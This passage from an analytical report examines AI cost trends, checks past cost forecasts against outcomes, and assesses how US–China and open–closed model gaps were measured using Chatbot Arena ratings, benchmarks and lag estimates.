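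Zhu's 40% decline and Roodman's 13-fold decline can both be right. Roodman tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score, so the figure applies to a buyer who needs a fixed level of ability and switches whenever a cheaper model appears. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, including the many that are poor value, and is closer to what a statistics office would publish. A company that built its product around one model in 2025 and kept it would have seen almost none of either decline.

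Zhu also found no proven fall in the price per completed task, in apparent contradiction to Roodman. The token counts for this finding came from one measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months, and they covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. Zhu accepts that such data cannot be used to test the 13-fold estimate.

Once token use is included, the cost of a benchmark question at a fixed score has still fallen between 5-fold and 13-fold a year, though this is well below the 50-fold median in the 2025 data. The decline may be even slower for real work, because people have to check and correct the results. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

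### The rising cost of the frontier

The most capable models did not get cheaper. In November 2021 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3, and in February 2025 it charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, which also used far more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks has risen 3-fold to 18-fold a year. They associate about half of the improvement in GPQA Diamond scores with higher spending per question. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running the high-effort version of o3 on the ARC-AGI reasoning test.

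Training costs rose as well. Epoch AI estimates them from the type and number of chips, how long the developer used them and what they would cost to rent. The 2025 Index gives these figures, adjusted for inflation:

| Model | Year | Estimated training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | $670 |
| RoBERTa Large | 2019 | $160,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $4 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $79 million |
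| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | $192 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | $170 million |

The estimates understate what a new model costs because they leave out failed experiments and salaries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Llama 3.1 405B was not the most expensive model of its time, so the small drop after Gemini 1.0 Ultra doesn't mean that costs had peaked. Developers had stopped publishing the details that Epoch AI needs to estimate costs. Company-wide spending kept growing quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, although much of this spending pays for answering customers' questions.

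### Grading the cost forecasts

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, published a draft report forecasting when AI would transform the economy. She estimated the computation needed to train such a system by analogy with the human brain and other biological "anchors", then estimated when somebody could afford it. The answer depended on three cost assumptions that can now be checked. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, a 2024 paper by Ben Cottier and colleagues, projected training costs by extending their past growth of 2.4-fold a year. Sam Altman gave a rule of thumb in a February 2025 essay, *Three Observations*, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about 10-fold every 12 months.

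| Forecast | Made in | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computation (Cotra) | 2020 | Halves every 2.5 years | Halves about every 1.9 years |
| Computation needed for a fixed result (Cotra) | 2020 | Halves every 2 to 3 years | Halves about every 8 months |
| Costliest training run in 2025 (Cotra) | 2020 | $1 billion | Probably about right |
| Costliest training run (Cottier and colleagues) | 2024 | Over $1 billion by 2027 | Probably reached early |
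| Cost of a fixed level of AI (Altman) | 2025 | Falls 10-fold a year | 5-fold to 13-fold on benchmarks |

Cotra assumed that hardware prices would fall slightly more slowly than they did. A 30% yearly decline halves prices every 1.9 years, and the difference between the assumed and actual declines adds up to less than a factor of two over five years.

The assumption about algorithms was much further off. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues' rate for inference, 3-fold a year, implies almost the same halving time. Over five years, Cotra's two rates together make a given result about 16 times cheaper, while the observed rates make it about 1,000 times cheaper. The comparison is imperfect because the observed rate is for reproducing what models can already do, and Cotra needed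 one for a system that did not yet exist. Progress of the first kind may be easier. Still, the gap is large enough that anyone who relied on the 2020 figures should have moved their forecast to an earlier date, as Cotra did in 2022.

There is less evidence on the most expensive training run. No estimate in the 2025 Index comes near $1 billion. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in July 2024 that runs costing about that much were already under way, and those runs would normally have finished by 2025. Amodei had an interest in making costs sound high, so his statement supports the two forecasts but doesn't prove them. Cotra's forecast is the more impressive because the largest language model of 2020 had cost about $4 million.

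Altman's rule has held up well, but the example he gave for it was wrong. He wrote in the essay that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. By Epoch AI's prices, it fell 5-fold, from $37.50 to $7.50. Altman probably had the smaller GPT-4o mini in mind, since its price of $0.26 was a 144-fold drop from GPT-4's. The investor Guido Appenzeller had already published the same 10-fold figure in 2024.

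The 5-fold and 13-fold estimates are only a partial test, because most of the data behind them overlap with the period before the essay. Roodman and Bye give one later case. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 a question with a model they call o3 and date to January 31, 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall, while the rule predicts 32-fold at most. (January 31 is the release date of o3-mini. If the model was o3, which came out later, the price fell even faster.) This is a single case, chosen to impress, and it starts from a newly reached level, where prices fall fastest. For levels that are two years old, the rule predicts a decline about twice as fast as the one Roodman and Bye measured.

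For forecasts of when AI will be cheaper than human labour, the starting price of a new ability therefore matters less than how long it has been available. If a task costs $3,000 when a model can first do it, it would cost about $18 two years later if prices fell 13-fold a year, or $120 if they fell 5-fold. A forecaster who dismissed the ability because of its starting price would probably have been wrong within two years.

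## How the US–China and open–closed gaps were measured, and whether they stayed narrow

Prices fall faster when several developers sell models of similar quality. The third headline finding of the 2025 Index was that several developers now did, because Chinese and open-weight models had nearly caught up with the leaders. The evidence comes mainly from users' votes on Chatbot Arena.

The site chooses ratings for all models so that the win rates they predict fit the votes as closely as possible. If one model's rating is *d* points above another's, then, leaving ties aside:

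expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a head-to-head comparison. A 100-point lead gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance, and a 400-point lead gives it a 91% chance, or odds of ten to one.

Stanford HAI reports the gaps as percentages of a rating. Between January 2024 and February 2025, the US lead over China fell from 9.26% to 1.70%, and the lead of closed models over open-weight ones fell from 8.04% to 1.70%. The final figures match because both compare the same two models. Google's top model, rated 1,385, was both the best American model and the best closed one, while DeepSeek's, rated 1,362, was both the best Chinese model and the best open-weight one. The two declines are therefore not independent evidence that gaps between models are narrowing.

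The percentages are a poor measure of how much better one model is than another, because only the difference between two ratings enters the formula and the zero of the scale is arbitrary. With the same votes, adding 1,000 to both ratings would cut the gap from 1.7% to about 1%, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 6.4%. The American lead did narrow, however. The 23-point gap means that users would prefer Google's model about 53% of the time. If the leader's rating in January 2024 was between 1,200 and 1,300, the 9.26% gap was a little over 100 points, or a win rate of about 65%.

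Votes also reward presentation. Arena-Hard-Auto, an automated test built from 500 Chatbot Arena questions, gives an idea of how much. OpenAI's o1-mini came first on it with 92.0, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came third with 85.2. After an adjustment for style, Claude rose to first with 86.4 and o1-mini fell to fourth with 79.3. In the 2026 Index's style-adjusted ratings, OpenAI's o1 becomes the US leader for February 2025 at 1,405 and DeepSeek-R1 is at 1,400, a gap so small that voters would be expected to prefer each model about half the time.

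### Benchmark gaps and the ceiling

Stanford HAI also compared the best American and Chinese scores on four benchmarks. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Benchmark | US lead, end of 2023 | US lead, end of 2024 | Share of the lead that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 17.5 points | 0.3 points | 98% |
| MATH | 24.3 points | 1.6 points | 93% |
| HumanEval | 31.6 points | 3.7 points | 88% |
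| MMMU | 13.5 points | 8.1 points | 40% |

The US lead shrank least on MMMU, which was the furthest from saturation. A ceiling on scores compresses the distance between models. Suppose one model has three times another's odds of getting a question right. If the weaker model scores 50%, the stronger one scores 75% and leads by 25 points, but if the weaker one scores 95%, the lead is only about three points. Some of the convergence on MMLU, MATH and HumanEval is therefore an effect of the ceiling, although Chinese models had to improve a great deal to get near it. Unlike those tests, MMMU uses images, which DeepSeek's V3 and R1 could not read, so its larger gap may partly reflect that weakness.

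The same pattern appeared in 2026, when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) found it within six points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond and three mathematics competitions, where both models scored 90% or more. DeepSeek's model was 33 points behind on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, 34 behind on a software test called PortBench and 39 behind on a hacking test. Saturation may not be the only reason the gaps differed, since the ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench tasks are not public and developers had less chance to train on them.

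### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

In 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on the Arena and publish only the best result. They counted 27 such versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Training on this data raises scores on Arena-style tests, so a high rating may partly reflect adaptation to the platform, as Stanford HAI notes.

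Testing many versions raises the top rating even when they are all equally good, because every rating contains some error. The highest-rated of 27 identical versions would, on average, score about two standard errors too high. With a standard error of ten points, that would be 20 points, almost as large as Google's lead over DeepSeek.

The Arena's operators replied that any developer could test models before release, and that the site publishes ratings only for the model a developer releases. This is a good answer to the problem of lucky scores if the published rating is based mostly on new votes, because luck in testing won't affect those. It doesn't address the complaint about unequal data as well, because developers keep what they learn from users' votes. Google and OpenAI, whose leading models are closed, had the most data, so if the critics are right, the Arena probably exaggerated the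 lead of closed models over DeepSeek in early 2025.

### The gaps reopened

The 2026 Index confirms that both gaps were wider in March 2026 than a year earlier. The win rates below follow from the formula.

| Date | Leader | Follower | Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4 (closed) | Vicuna-13B (open-weight) | 174 | 73% |
| August 2024 | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | 7 | 51% |
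| February 2025 | o1 (US, closed) | DeepSeek-R1 (China, open-weight) | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | GLM-5 (open-weight) | 49 | 57% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (US) | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview (China) | 39 | 56% |

As percentages of the ratings, the US lead was 2.7% and the closed lead was 3.3%. (The body of the chapter has 3.4% for the closed lead. Dividing the 49 points by the leader's rating gives the lower figure, and dividing them by the follower's gives the higher one.)

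Stanford HAI describes the open–closed gap as having "reopened" and the US–China gap as having "effectively closed", although both had grown and their sizes differ by only ten points. The second description has some support, since four American developers at the top were within 22 points of one another and the best Chinese model was only 17 points below OpenAI's. But a reader who saw only the two headlines would think the gaps had moved in opposite directions.

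The size of the gap depends heavily on when it is measured. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, so the 2025 Index measured the gap just after a Chinese release and before the next round of American ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says the gap "resets every release cycle".

Another such moment came in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which builds the part of a website that users see. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it was well behind the best US models in cyber tests. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the best US models got to step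 28.5. On 41 known flaws in browser software, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best models did so for about 20. The two results are compatible because a model can be excellent at making web pages people like and still be well behind at long technical tasks.

Percentage estimates of the US lead remained just as hard to compare. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the lead shrank from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and about 3% after a DeepSeek release in September. The same article reports that Stanford HAI had put the lead at 2.7% in March, so the two sets of figures can't be on the same scale. By October, the four leading models on the Epoch Capabilities Index were all American and closed, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

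### Lags in months

A lag in months is easier to interpret. The usual method is to take the best trailing model on a given date and find how much earlier the leading models reached the same level. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and CAISI does it with its own set of tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) each estimated the lag in hacking skills. Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026), quotes the UK AISI estimate. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the lag in days for individual models.

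| Source | Who trails | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
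| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |

The best open-weight models of early 2026 came from Chinese developers. Epoch AI's gap estimate of four months and CAISI's of eight therefore cover nearly the same models, and most of the difference between them must come from the methods.

Epoch AI uses a lenient test for catching up. It repeatedly resamples the benchmark scores and recalculates the index, and it counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of these trials. If catching up required a higher score outright, the average lag would be six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, but Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, in November 2025. Epoch AI adds that its estimate of the lag may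 be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies sometimes withhold their best closed models.

CAISI uses almost the same mathematics as Chatbot Arena, but its models compete against tasks instead of each other. Each model *i* has a capability θ, each task *j* has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI then converts the results to a scale like the Arena's, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point lead means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about as good as models only two months old.

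CAISI is an American agency judging a Chinese competitor, so it isn't neutral, and outsiders can't rerun its private tests. But it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond. The six-month disagreement therefore more likely comes from the choice of tests than from an error in running them. The gap is probably closer to eight months for difficult, unfamiliar work, and two to four months for the kind of problem found in public benchmarks.

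It is harder to tell whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's open-weight figure rose from three months to four, while UK AISI's fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that long comparisons are also difficult because every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so no single set can measure models from all of them. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could reach nine months, citing US export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers.

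### Predictions about catching up

In May 2023 a leaked memo by a Google researcher argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. It described Google's lead in quality over open models as slight and shrinking fast, and predicted that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were comparable. The 2025 Index treats the convergence of Arena ratings as "validating" such predictions. The rating gap between the first and tenth models had fallen from 11.9% to 5.4%.

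That verdict is too generous. The lead was large in May 2023, when users would have preferred GPT-4 to the best open-weight model 73% of the time. As the memo predicted, it shrank, and by August 2024 it had almost gone, but then it came back. The memo's prediction about payment has done worse. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026, even though they considered open-weight models capable of much of the same work by then. But China Daily reports that a DeepSeek model was the most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Competitors can evidently reproduce a given ability within months, yet customers still pay heavily for the newest one. Whether that amounts to a moat depends on profits, which Arena ratings don't measure.

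The belief that China was years behind is easier to test. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said in April 2024 that Chinese companies were possibly two years behind the leading American ones. Looking back in October 2026, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap had been two to three years before DeepSeek emerged and two to three months afterwards. Epoch AI's index put the Chinese lag at between four and 14 months from 2023 to 2025, so by that measure, Zhang overstated the gap before DeepSeek and understated it afterwards. The index covers only what released models can do, so China could still have been two years behind in chips or original research, both of which Chinese experts quoted in the China Daily article name as weaknesses.

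Epoch AI made a more careful forecast in November 2024. It estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind and expected the lag to shorten in 2025 because Meta was planning a much larger Llama model. Epoch's later average of three months does not by itself confirm the forecast, because it also covers 2023 and 2024, for which the earlier report had found a lag of about a year. Much of the apparent improvement must therefore come from the new index and its lenient rule. Arena ratings do support a narrowing by early 2025, but Epoch was wrong about the cause. The models that closed the gap came from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, while Meta's Arena rating stayed flat and its 2026 model Muse Spark was not open-weight.

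The most precise prediction came from Dborin (2026), *Prediction*, which in June 2026 extended the shrinking open–closed lag on one popular index and found that it would reach zero around December 3, 2026. Dborin did not believe this result, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had been flat at just under five months. The flat average proved a better guide than the shrinking trend, as on December 3 Raschka found Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind.

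Mozilla's figures can be extrapolated in the same way. By its estimate, the length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models, and open-weight models currently lag by 4.4 months. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Dborin's example is a reason to doubt that the rates will hold, since a few releases by either side can change such a trend.
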